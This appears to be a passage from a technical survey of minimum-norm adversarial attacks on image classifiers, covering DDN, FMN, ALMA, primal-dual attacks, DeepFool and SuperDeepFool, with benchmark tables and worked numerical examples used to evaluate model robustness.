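Rony and colleagues compared DDN with the full Carlini-Wagner search and with the faster DeepFool. They ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, using small undefended networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and Inception v3 for ImageNet. When calculating the median distance, they counted each failed attack as the distance to a uniform grey image.

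| Dataset | Attack | Success | Median L2 | Gradients | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 1.412 | 54,007 | 857 |
| | DeepFool | 75.4% | 2.291 | 98 | – |
| | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 1.451 | 100 | 1.5 |
| | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 1.434 | 1,000 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.145 | 36,009 | 1,793 |
| | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.150 | 25 | – |
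| | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 |
| | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.132 | 1,000 | 47.6 |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.398 | 21,309 | 127,756 |
| | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.266 | 41 | – |
| | DDN, 100 steps | 99.6% | 0.323 | 100 | 594 |
| | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.319 | 1,000 | 5,934 |

The times are for all 1,000 images on one GPU. DeepFool has no time listed because the available version ran on a CPU, one image at a time.

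With 100 steps, DDN was hundreds of times faster than the full Carlini-Wagner search. It found smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but on MNIST its median perturbation was about 3% larger, and using 1,000 steps reduced the gap only to 1.6%.

On ImageNet, DeepFool's median perturbation was 17% smaller than that of DDN with 1,000 steps, though DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images. Its average over successful attacks was larger, at 0.380 compared with 0.362 for the same DDN run. DeepFool seems to have found closer adversarial examples for typical images and much more distant ones for a minority. Rounding may also have worsened DDN's results, because a perturbation this small, spread over a large image, changes most pixel values by less than one level.

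The fairest way to test the radius idea is to compare DDN and Carlini-Wagner at the same iteration budget. Rony and colleagues ran two 100-iteration versions of Carlini-Wagner, the better of which had a median perturbation norm of 1.641 on MNIST, 0.154 on CIFAR-10 and 0.959 on ImageNet. DDN's medians were 12%, 13% and 66% smaller. The Carlini-Wagner constant was tuned to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 1 or 10 on ImageNet, whereas Rony and colleagues describe DDN's settings as fixed throughout. However, in an earlier workshop version they mention a higher $\gamma$ for the 100-step MNIST run, but report the same figures that they attribute to $\gamma = 0.05$ in the later paper.

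DDN's advantage in reliability is clearest in targeted attacks. For the most difficult target class of each MNIST image, where the short Carlini-Wagner versions often failed, 100 steps of DDN always succeeded. The average norm was 2.60, compared with 2.54 for the full Carlini-Wagner search. On CIFAR-10, the full search had a slightly smaller average norm than even 1,000 steps of DDN (0.391 compared with 0.405). DDN also took first place for untargeted attacks in the NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where entrants had only black-box access.

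### FMN and other norms

DDN works only in L2, because it always rescales the perturbation. The Fast Minimum-norm attack (FMN), designed by Pintor and colleagues, keeps the adjustable radius but projects the perturbation onto a ball instead of rescaling it. FMN works in L1, L2, L-infinity and L0, which counts the changed values.

Take the perturbation $(0.3, -0.4, 0.05)$ and shrink it to a smaller radius in three of these norms:

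| Norm and radius | Rescaling gives | Projection gives |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.2 | (0.15, −0.2, 0.025) | (0.2, −0.2, 0.05) |
| L1, 0.5 | (0.2, −0.267, 0.033) | (0.2, −0.3, 0) |
| L0, 1 | impossible | (0, −0.4, 0) |

In L-infinity, rescaling leaves most pixels below the limit, although they could change more without increasing the norm. In L1, it never returns a pixel to its original value, so the perturbation cannot become sparse. In L0, it doesn't change the norm, because non-zero entries stay non-zero.

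FMN also sets its radius differently. DDN has to walk to the boundary by a fixed percentage per step, but the lead $L$ and its gradient already indicate how far away the boundary is. Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it uses

$$\epsilon_k = \|\delta_{k-1}\|_p + \frac{L(x+\delta_{k-1})}{\|\nabla L(x+\delta_{k-1})\|_q}$$

The fraction is the remaining distance to the boundary if the network is linear from the current point on. The norm $q$ in the denominator is the dual of $p$, which gives the fastest possible decrease in $L$ per unit of $p$-distance. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other.

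The earlier two-pixel image, with a lead of 2 and rates of 3 and 4, is 0.4 from the boundary in L2. In L-infinity both pixels can change by the full amount, so the rates add up and the distance is 2/7 ≈ 0.29. In L1 the smallest change that reaches the boundary alters only the second pixel, so the distance is 2/4 = 0.5. In the worked run, where the boundary is flat and 0.5 away, FMN's first estimate is exactly 0.5, whereas DDN takes 15 steps to come within 3%.

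Once FMN has an adversarial example, it changes the radius by factors of $1-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, like DDN. But when FMN decreases the radius, it caps the result at the smallest adversarial norm found so far. It also decays $\gamma$ to 0.0001 by the end of the run, which dampens the oscillation around the boundary. Rony and colleagues had tried a decaying $\gamma$ in their workshop version and found that it helped, but they left it out because they considered it too specific to the data and model. FMN takes its gradient from the lead $L$ instead of the cross-entropy. It can also start from an image of another class, after a ten-step binary search along the line between that image and the original.

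FMN's biggest gains were in L1, where the alternatives were weaker. On Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, its median L1 norm was 3.04, compared with 3.75 for the next best attack. Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD on two undefended ImageNet networks at one fixed radius per norm, a setting that should favour PGD. With 1,000 queries each, FMN succeeded more often in five of the six cases and tied in the other.

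DDN and FMN can be compared directly in L2. The table gives median norms after 1,000 forward passes. For the first pair of columns, Pintor and colleagues ran each attack several times per image with different settings and kept the best result. For the second pair, they used the same settings for every image.

| Model | DDN, best per image | FMN, best per image | DDN, same settings | FMN, same settings |
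|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.61 |
| MNIST, trained on L-infinity attacks | 1.71 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 1.42 |
| MNIST, trained on DDN examples | 2.56 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| MNIST, trained with interval bounds | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with extra data | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
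| CIFAR-10, trained on DDN examples | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In L2, FMN is more of an alternative to DDN than a replacement. FMN does better on most models when each image gets its own settings. With shared settings, which most people would use, each attack does better three times and they tie once. Outside the two difficult MNIST models, the differences are under 10%, and both attacks came within 10% of their final norm in fewer than 30 queries.

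### A self-adaptive norm factor

FMN reduces $\gamma$ on a schedule fixed in advance. Liu and Cao, in *Self-adaptive Norm Update for Faster Gradient-based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2021), instead adjust $\gamma$ according to whether the search has just crossed the boundary. Their version of DDN compares the last two images. If both are adversarial or neither is, $\gamma$ grows by a small percentage. If only one is, $\gamma$ shrinks. The rest of DDN stays the same.

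The new attack is claimed to need up to 30% fewer iterations than DDN. With 70 steps, it had slightly lower average norms than DDN with 100 on all three datasets: 1.446 against 1.447 on MNIST, 0.1669 against 0.1676 on CIFAR-10 and 0.472 against 0.477 on ImageNet. The advantage was larger in shorter runs. With 50 steps each on CIFAR-10, the new attack averaged 0.168 and DDN 0.190. At 1,000 steps, the two were practically equal. When Liu and Cao used the shorter attack for adversarial training, training time fell from 44.2 to 36.1 hours on CIFAR-10 and by about 20% on MNIST, with similar robustness.

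It's not clear how much of this comes from the adaptation. Liu and Cao chose a different starting $\gamma$ for each dataset (0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in the untargeted attacks), while DDN kept 0.05 everywhere. In the flat-boundary example, plain DDN with a constant $\gamma$ of 0.2 reaches a radius of 0.501 at step 14, compared with step 33 for the usual setting. That is partly luck, because the result depends on where the multiples fall, but a tuned constant would have been a fairer baseline. The training saving still applies to anyone who would otherwise use DDN's default settings.

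### Where the radius methods fail

Both attacks take their direction from the gradient. Normalising the gradient helps when it is small, but if the logits are very large, as they are after defensive distillation, the cross-entropy gradient can round to exactly zero, leaving no direction to follow. DDN can then keep enlarging its radius without finding a direction to move in. Pintor and colleagues use the difference between logits because this problem affects it less.

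Logits don't help if the network is flat around the image. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term gradient masking for defences that hide useful gradients in this or other ways, and note that new attacks broke several defences shortly after they were accepted at a major 2018 conference. Flat regions can also make FMN's linear estimate of the distance much too large. With a lead of 2 and a gradient of norm 0.01, the estimate is 200, while no two MNIST images are more than 28 apart in L2. The radius then doesn't limit the first steps. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions explain FMN's weaker results on the MNIST model trained with interval bounds. They suggest averaging gradients over randomly perturbed copies of the image, but did not test this.

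A usable gradient may also lead to the wrong part of the boundary. Suppose the boundary comes within 0.5 of the image on one side and within 0.8 on the other, and the early steps go toward the second side. Where the boundary touches the sphere of radius 0.8, the gradient is parallel to the perturbation, so neither the projection nor a smaller radius moves the search sideways. DDN will converge to the point at 0.8 and never find the nearer one.

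Such errors can be large. On the MNIST model trained on L-infinity attacks, DDN's median was 1.71 even with the best settings for each image, while FMN's was 1.23 on the same images. DDN therefore overestimated the median margin by at least 39%, and by at least 63% with shared settings. On the model trained with interval bounds, FMN instead overestimated the median margin by at least 19% with the best settings. The error isn't visible in either attack's output, because the attack still succeeds and the norm stops falling. Running both and keeping the smaller perturbation for each image takes twice as much computation, but the resulting bound is at least as tight as either attack's alone.

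## Augmented Lagrangian and primal-dual attacks

DDN and FMN replace the penalty weight with a radius, which works only if rescaling or projection is easy under the chosen distance measure. For many measures of how different two images look, neither is easy. Augmented Lagrangian and primal-dual attacks keep the weight but adjust it during the optimization, so they need neither an outer search over constants nor a projection onto a ball.

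### The general method

Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell proposed the augmented Lagrangian method in 1969 for constrained optimisation in general. To minimise a function $g(x)$ subject to $h(x) < 0$, it works with the combined objective

$$G(x) = g(x) + P(h(x), \rho, \mu)$$

where $P$ is a penalty that grows with $h$. The multiplier $\mu$ is the slope of the penalty at $h = 0$, and it takes the place of the penalty weight $C$. The parameter $\rho$ controls how quickly the slope rises when $x$ violates the constraint and how quickly it falls when $x$ satisfies it. One round has three steps:

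1. Minimise $G$ approximately, starting from the previous solution.
2. Set $\mu$ to the slope of $P$ with respect to $h$ at the new solution.
3. If $h$ has not improved enough since the last round, multiply $\rho$ by a fixed factor, typically between 2 and 100.

The weight goes up if the solution still violates the constraint, because the slope there is larger than $\mu$, and goes down if the solution satisfies the constraint by a margin. The slope is a sensible new estimate of the Lagrange multiplier because, at a minimum of $G$, the gradient of $g$ and the slope times the gradient of $h$ sum to zero, and the multiplier meets the same condition at the solution of the constrained problem.

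The two images from the linear example show how this works. Their boundaries are at distances 2 and 0.2, and their correct multipliers are 2 and 0.02. A common choice of penalty is

$$P(h, \rho, \mu) = \frac{1}{2\rho}\left(\max(0,\, \mu + \rho h)^2 - \mu^2\right)$$

whose slope is $\max(0, \mu + \rho h)$. If $g$ is the squared distance, $h$ is the lead, and both images start with $\mu = \rho = 1$, exact minimisation in each round gives:

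| Round | First image: distance | New $\mu$ | Second image: distance | New $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.667 | 1.667 | 0.2488 | 0.0249 |
| 2 | 1.889 | 1.889 | 0.2002 | 0.0200 |
| 3 | 1.963 | 1.963 | 0.2000 | 0.0200 |
| 4 | 1.988 | 1.988 | 0.2000 | 0.0200 |

The multiplier allows the same starting values to work for both images. If $\mu$ stayed at zero, the first image would reach a distance of only 1.33 with $\rho = 1$ and 1.99 with $\rho = 100$, never quite reaching 2. A $\rho$ as large as 100 also makes the objective very steep in one direction, which slows gradient descent.

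### ALMA

In a deep network, every row of that table would require a separate optimisation with many gradient steps. Rony and colleagues found the textbook method uncompetitive because a typical attack has only a few hundred steps in total. The method also needs a rule for when to stop each inner minimisation. A good rule is hard to design and would make the attack's length unpredictable.

Their attack, the Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks (ALMA), merges the two loops and updates the image and the multiplier at every step. It starts from the original image with $\mu = \rho = 1$. Each iteration then does the following:

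1. Run the current image through the model and compute the constraint value $d$, which is positive while the prediction is correct.
2. Compute the slope $\hat{\mu}$ of the penalty at $d$.
3. Replace $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\hat{\mu}$, and keep the result between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{12}$.
4. Add the penalty, with the new $\mu$, to the distance from the original image, and backpropagate to get the gradient with respect to the pixels.
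5. Take a gradient step and clip the pixels to their valid range.
6. After every tenth iteration, decide whether to raise $\rho$.

At the end, ALMA returns the closest adversarial image it has found.

The constraint value is a scaled version of the lead. If $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits,

$$d = \frac{f_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x')}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

With logits of 10, 6 and 2 and a correct prediction, $d = 4/8 = 0.5$. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves $d$ unchanged, so the right weight no longer depends on the scale of the logits. $d$ also never exceeds 1, which makes it easier to use the same settings for different models. Croce and Hein had earlier designed this ratio, with the opposite sign, as a loss for fixed-budget attacks.

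For the penalty, ALMA uses a function known as $P_2$:

$$P_2(d, \rho, \mu) = \begin{cases} \mu d + \mu\rho d^2 + \frac{1}{6}\rho^2 d^3 & \text{if } d \geq 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu d}{1 - \rho d} & \text{if } d < 0 \end{cases}$$

Its slope is $\mu + 2\mu\rho d + \frac{1}{2}\rho^2 d^2$ on the correctly classified side and $\mu/(1-\rho d)^2$ on the misclassified side. With $\mu = \rho = 1$, the slope is 2.125 at $d = 0.5$ and 0.44 at $d = -0.5$.

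An earlier comparison of penalty functions had ranked $P_2$ second in robustness, behind PHRQuad. Rony and colleagues still preferred $P_2$ because its steeper slope makes $\mu$ change faster. If $d$ stays at 0.5 for an image, with $\rho = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the penalty from the linear example increases $\mu$ by 0.05 per step, to 3.5 after 50 steps, while $P_2$ increases it by more than 10% per step, to about 132. Fast growth matters because the best weight can vary by several orders of magnitude between images.

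ALMA multiplies $\rho$ by 1.2 only if the run has not yet found an adversarial example and $d$ has fallen by less than 5% over the last ten steps. A larger $\rho$ makes the boundary easier to cross but tends to make the final perturbation larger. The factor of 1.2 is small by textbook standards because ALMA updates its penalty much more often than textbook methods do.

### The moving average and the step size

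Step 3 of ALMA averages the new slope with the old multiplier. Without this averaging, $\mu$ repeatedly jumps to high values, which makes the penalty dominate the objective and the perturbation grow. Rony and colleagues demonstrate this on one MNIST image and an undefended network. The final L2 norm was 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with $\alpha = 0.9$, a 20% reduction. The unaveraged run sometimes had a smaller perturbation partway through, but the model still classified the image correctly at those points. With only one image, the test illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of the typical gain. Too much averaging also makes the multiplier slow to react, so ALMA uses $\alpha = 0.5$ for runs of 100 steps and 0.9 for runs of 1,000.

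The step size has to suit distances on very different scales. A typical adversarial example might be at a distance of 1 from the original in L2 and 0.01 in another measure. ALMA therefore chooses the initial learning rate separately for each image, so that one step along the gradient of $d$ produces a set distance $\epsilon$. It finds the rate by a line search followed by a binary search. The user sets $\epsilon$ once for each distance measure. About a tenth of the expected final distance works well, and for L2, Rony and colleagues use 0.1 on all datasets and models.

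ALMA keeps the learning rate constant until it finds its first adversarial example, then decays the rate exponentially to a hundredth of its initial value. Each step uses momentum and RMSProp, which divides each coordinate's gradient by a running average of its recent size. RMSProp normally starts this average at zero, which can make the first step very large, so ALMA starts it at one.

Two earlier attacks also used Lagrange multipliers, but they split the problem between two copies of the perturbation and used the multipliers to keep the copies equal. They still handled misclassification with an ordinary Carlini-Wagner penalty, so they kept the original problem of choosing the penalty's weight.

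### Perceptual distances

ALMA needs only the value and gradient of a distance, so it can use measures designed to match human vision. CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours. People usually cannot see a difference below 1, but they can see one between 2 and 10 at a glance. LPIPS compares the internal features that a neural network, here AlexNet, computes for two images. Neither measure has a simple formula for the nearest image within a given distance, so the DDN approach doesn't apply directly.

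As a baseline, Rony and colleagues built a Carlini-Wagner attack for each measure, with nine search steps of up to 1,000 iterations. The table compares the median distances of these attacks with those of ALMA after 1,000 iterations. The CIEDE2000 figures combine the colour differences of all pixels, so the visibility thresholds for single colours don't apply to them directly. The LPIPS figures are multiplied by 100.

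| Model | CIEDE2000: Carlini-Wagner | CIEDE2000: ALMA | LPIPS: Carlini-Wagner | LPIPS: ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L-infinity attacks | 2.12 | 2.08 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 attacks | 1.63 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 1.82 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 0.80 | 0.13 | 2.39 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, trained on L2 attacks | 1.64 | 1.34 | 2.22 | 2.90 |
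| ImageNet, trained on L-infinity attacks | 2.05 | 1.46 | 1.68 | 2.11 |

ALMA found smaller CIEDE2000 perturbations than the Carlini-Wagner version for every model, though only 2% to 3% smaller on the two defended CIFAR-10 models. It also used only 1,000 gradient passes per image, while the Carlini-Wagner version used 4,500 to 7,700.

On LPIPS, the Carlini-Wagner version matched or beat ALMA only for the adversarially trained models, although Rony and colleagues report this result for both datasets without that restriction. ALMA did much better on the two undefended models, enough to give it the better average on ImageNet. On the defended CIFAR-10 models, ALMA's median distance was two to three times larger than the Carlini-Wagner version's. An accurate margin matters most for defended models, so ALMA's LPIPS distances for them are best treated as loose upper bounds.

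ALMA also beat the published attacks for these measures by wide margins, but those comparisons are less informative. For CIEDE2000, the average distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.78 for ALMA and 2.72 for PerC-AL. Rony and colleagues found errors in PerC-AL's code that gave wrong distances and gradients. For LPIPS, they compared ALMA with a fixed-budget attack that they had turned into a minimum-norm attack by binary search.

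ALMA can perform much worse in short runs. Cutting the steps from 1,000 to 100 raised its median LPIPS distance on the CIFAR-10 model trained on L-infinity attacks from 1.01 to 6.76, above the fixed-budget competitor's 5.06. Rony and colleagues advise against using fewer than 100 iterations.

### Primal-dual gradient descent

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, treat the attack as a game between two players. One player chooses the perturbation $\delta$ (the primal variable) to make the combined objective small. The other chooses the weight $\lambda$ on misclassification (the dual variable) to make it large, which punishes the first player for leaving the prediction correct. Their primal-dual gradient descent attack, PDGD, lets both players move at every iteration:

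1. Take a descent step on $\|\delta\| + \lambda \log(1 + e^{L(x+\delta)})$ with Adam, and clip the image to valid pixel values.
2. Raise $\lambda$ if the model still classifies the image correctly, and lower it if not.
3. Keep the perturbation if it is the smallest adversarial one so far.

The logistic term is a smooth stand-in for misclassification. It is about 4.02 when the correct class leads by 4, 0.69 at the boundary and 0.02 when a wrong class leads by 4. Because the term never reaches zero, a rule that raised $\lambda$ whenever it was positive would keep raising $\lambda$ forever. Matyasko and Chau therefore update $\lambda$ according to the model's actual prediction. The two players then optimise different functions, and theory guarantees only a weak kind of equilibrium, not the smallest perturbation.

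PDGD updates the weight $\lambda$ on a logarithmic scale, so each update multiplies $\lambda$ by a factor and keeps it positive. DDN updates its radius in much the same way. Unlike in PDGD and DDN, the change in ALMA's multiplier also depends on how far the constraint value is from zero. Like ALMA, PDGD smooths the weight with a moving average.

The printed equations differ from the rule in the text. Their indicator equals 1 when the image is misclassified, so ascent would raise the weight after the attack has succeeded. An implementation should follow the text.

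### The proximal step

PDGD needs the gradient of the norm, which causes problems outside L2. The L1 norm has a kink at zero, so plain subgradient descent converges slowly. The L0 norm has zero gradient almost everywhere. For the L-infinity norm, a gradient step changes only the largest entry, which caused the oscillation in the L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The second attack, primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD), takes the gradient of the misclassification term alone and handles the norm in a separate step. After a gradient step has produced a perturbation $v$, PDPGD replaces it with

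$$\text{prox}_{s}(v) = \arg\min_{u} \left( \|u\| + \frac{1}{2s}\|u - v\|_2^2 \right)$$

This is the point that best balances a small norm against staying close to $v$. The strength $s$ falls as the weight on misclassification rises, so the step shrinks the perturbation less while the model still classifies the image correctly. For $v = (0.3, -0.4, 0.05)$ and $s = 0.06$, the results are:

| Norm | Result | What the step does |
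|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.3, −0.34, 0.05) | lowers the largest entries to a common level |
| L2 | (0.264, −0.352, 0.044) | scales every entry by the same factor |
| L1 | (0.24, −0.34, 0) | moves every entry towards zero by $s$ |
| L0 | (0, −0.4, 0) | removes entries smaller than $\sqrt{2s} \approx 0.35$ |

In L-infinity, changes of 0.5 and 0.499 now shrink together, both to 0.4495 when $s = 0.1$. The L1 step is the same shrinkage the elastic-net attack uses.

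For colour images in L0, Matyasko and Chau apply the hard threshold to whole pixels, because a pixel is altered whether one colour channel changes or all three. This threshold may not be the best choice in practice, since Scionis and colleagues got sparser perturbations when they replaced it with a smoother approximation in L0 PDPGD.

### How well the primal-dual attacks work

Matyasko and Chau tested their attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, with one undefended and two adversarially trained models per dataset. Their attacks found the smallest average perturbation in 35 of the 36 comparisons across the four norms. The exception was an L1 test on the reduced ImageNet, where the elastic-net attack averaged 40.4 and PDPGD averaged 47.9.

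The gains were largest in L1 and L0. On the MNIST model trained on L-infinity attacks, PDPGD's average L1 norm was 2.32, a third smaller than the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack's 3.48, with 100 random starts for each attack. In L2, the average improvement over the second-best attack was between 2.5% and 4.2%, depending on the dataset.

These figures depend heavily on restarts. Each run has 500 iterations, and the best results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 use 100 runs per image. On the same MNIST model, with an L-infinity radius of 0.325, measured robust accuracy was 65.3% after one run, 60.0% after ten and 56.7% after 100. Restarts also lowered the robust accuracy measured with PGD, from 73.4% to 59.0%.

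With only ten restarts, the L2 attack found smaller perturbations than DDN on all six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. The difference was between 2% and 7% on five of them and 35% on the MNIST model trained on L-infinity attacks, where DDN probably converges to the wrong part of the boundary. The ten restarts took about seven times as long as a 1,000-step DDN run on CIFAR-10, and about half as long as a 10,000-step DDN run on MNIST. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the learned weight from the effect of starting in several places, since DDN always starts from the original image.

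### Learning the weight or replacing it

DDN's settings are easy to interpret because its radius is a distance, whereas ALMA's multiplier has no such direct meaning. ALMA also has more settings, though Rony and colleagues kept all but $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ fixed in every experiment. However, adapting ALMA to a new distance measure requires only a differentiable formula and a value for $\epsilon$. Rony and colleagues also ran it with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity for which they knew of no other gradient-based attack.

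ALMA in its original form does not cover the L-infinity norm, even though that norm has a gradient almost everywhere. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) adds a proximal step to ALMA to handle it.

The same attack shows that multipliers also help when there are many constraints. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so an attacker who wants all of them wrong has a separate constraint for each pixel, potentially millions in total. The attack gives each constraint its own multiplier, which can rise for the pixels whose class is hardest to change, while a single radius cannot prioritize some pixels over others. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses the same principle to find one perturbation that works on many inputs while meeting several other conditions.

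For adversarial training, the main concern is how many steps the multiplier needs to settle. A good starting multiplier is harder to guess than a good starting radius, because it depends on both the margin and the model's steepness at the boundary. Matyasko and Chau leave combining their attack with adversarial training to future work, and Rony and colleagues test ALMA only as an evaluation tool.

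## Attacks that follow the geometry of the decision boundary

For a linear classifier, the nearest adversarial example needs no search, because a formula gives it directly. If the lead $L$ of the true class has the same gradient $w$ everywhere, the smallest L2 perturbation is

$$\delta^{\star} = -\frac{L(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

For the two-pixel image with a lead of 2 and rates of 3 and 4, this gives $-\frac{2}{25}(3, 4) = (-0.24, -0.32)$, which has length 0.4. Geometric attacks replace the deep network with a linear approximation around the current point, solve the easier linear problem, and repeat from the new point. They don't need a penalty weight, because they compute the distance to the boundary instead of trading it off against misclassification.

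### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied the linear formula repeatedly. With two classes, each iteration moves the image to

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{L(x_i)}{\|\nabla L(x_i)\|_2^2}\, \nabla L(x_i)$$

With more classes, there is one boundary for each rival class, and DeepFool has to choose between them:

1. For every class $k$ other than the original one, compute how far its logit trails and the gradient of that gap.
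2. Divide the gap by the norm of its gradient, which gives the estimated distance to the boundary with class $k$:

$$d_k = \frac{f_y(x_i) - f_k(x_i)}{\|\nabla f_y(x_i) - \nabla f_k(x_i)\|_2}$$

3. Step straight to the boundary with the smallest $d_k$.
4. Stop if the prediction has changed. Otherwise, return to step 1.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02.

The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. If one class trails by 2 with a gradient norm of 5, and another trails by 3 with a gradient norm of 10, their boundaries are 0.4 and 0.3 away, so DeepFool moves towards the class that trails by 3. DeepFool multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 because the steps often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it.

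Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations on the networks they tested, and that its perturbations were slightly smaller than those of the L-BFGS attack. They acknowledge that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. With two classes, it is a form of Newton's method for finding a point where $L$ is zero. It accepts any such point, and after the first step its updates do not use the original image.

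For example, suppose an image has pixel values $u = 0.1$ and $v = 0.5$, and the lead is $L = 1 - 4uv$, which gives a curved boundary. The lead starts at 0.8 and its gradient is $(-2, -0.4)$, so DeepFool mostly changes the first pixel. One step takes the image to (0.485, 0.577), where the model misclassifies it, and the attack stops at a distance of 0.392. The nearest boundary point is (0.379, 0.660), at a distance of 0.321, so DeepFool's perturbation is 22% longer than necessary even before the final multiplication.

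### Two conditions for a smallest perturbation

Where the boundary is smooth and no pixel is at its limit, a smallest L2 perturbation has to meet two conditions:

- It ends on the boundary. If it went past, a shorter version of the same perturbation would also work.
- It is perpendicular to the boundary at that point, so it is parallel to the gradient of $L$ there. If it were at a slant, sliding along the boundary would bring the image closer to the original.

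In the example, DeepFool's perturbation overshoots the decision boundary and isn't perpendicular to it. Shortening the perturbation until it just touches the boundary reduces its length from 0.392 to 0.347, but it is still about 26 degrees away from perpendicular.

A minimum-norm perturbation must end on the decision boundary and be perpendicular to it, but meeting these conditions does not guarantee that a perturbation is the smallest. If the boundary is a circle of radius 1 and the image lies halfway between the centre and the edge, the nearest boundary point is 0.5 away and the farthest is 1.5 away, yet the perturbations to both points meet the conditions. An attack such as DDN can therefore meet both conditions without finding the nearest part of the boundary.

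In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested whether DeepFool's perturbations end on the decision boundary, as minimal ones would. They shrank each perturbation by a range of factors, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. If the perturbations were minimal, the misclassification rate would drop as soon as the factor fell below 1. It dropped sharply only near 0.9, so a typical perturbation was roughly 10% longer than needed to cross the boundary in the same direction.

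They also measured the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the gradient at its endpoint. A perturbation perpendicular to the boundary has a cosine of 1. DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, a larger network. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees, so on ResNet-18 the perturbations ran almost parallel to the local boundary.

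Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also added a final line search to DeepFool to shorten each perturbation until it just reaches the boundary. This corrects the perturbation's length but not its direction, so comparing the results with those of their own attack, SuperDeepFool, gives a rough idea of how much the errors in length and direction each contribute.

| CIFAR-10 model | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool with line search |
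|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Trained on DDN examples | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Adversarially trained, second model | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Adversarially trained, third model | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

The line search shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19%, but they were still 9% to 78% longer than SuperDeepFool's. The remaining difference must come from the direction of the perturbations. The exact contribution of each factor is uncertain, because the paper's main comparison gives DeepFool a median of 0.26, not 0.19, on an undefended network of the same type.

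### SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool adds a step that corrects the direction. After DeepFool has found a misclassified image $x + \delta$, the attack computes the gradient $w$ of the gap between the two classes at that image, and keeps only the part of $\delta$ that is parallel to it:

$$\delta \leftarrow \frac{\delta^{\top} w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

Geometrically, this step draws a plane through the misclassified image, parallel to the local boundary, and moves to the point on the plane nearest to the original image. If the model classifies the new image correctly, DeepFool resumes from there; otherwise, the attack stops. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that five or six rounds are usually enough.

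In the two-pixel example, the gradient at DeepFool's endpoint is proportional to (0.577, 0.485), so the projection moves some of the change from the first pixel to the second. The distance falls from 0.392 to 0.344. The image is still misclassified, so the attack stops. A line search then reduces the distance to 0.328, about 2% above the minimum. The angle to the perpendicular falls from 26 to 14 degrees.

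The number of DeepFool steps and projections in each round can vary. The table compares plain DeepFool (first row) with four combinations of steps and projections, on a small CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture that Rony and colleagues used to test DDN.

| DeepFool steps per round | Projections per round | Gradients | Median L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until misclassified | None | 14 | 0.15 |
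| 1 | 1 | 22 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 3 | 26 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 0.11 |
| Until misclassified | 1 | 32 | 0.10 |

The last version, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use everywhere else, cuts the median by a third but uses a little over twice as many gradients. Repeating the projection made the result worse. Each projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle to the gradient, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues speculate that several in a row can pull the image far back from the boundary and undo DeepFool's progress. They prove that repeated projections either converge to a perturbation perpendicular to the boundary or shrink it to zero. They also prove that DeepFool's steps reach the boundary if the gradient stays large enough and changes slowly enough, but they have no such proof for the two steps combined.

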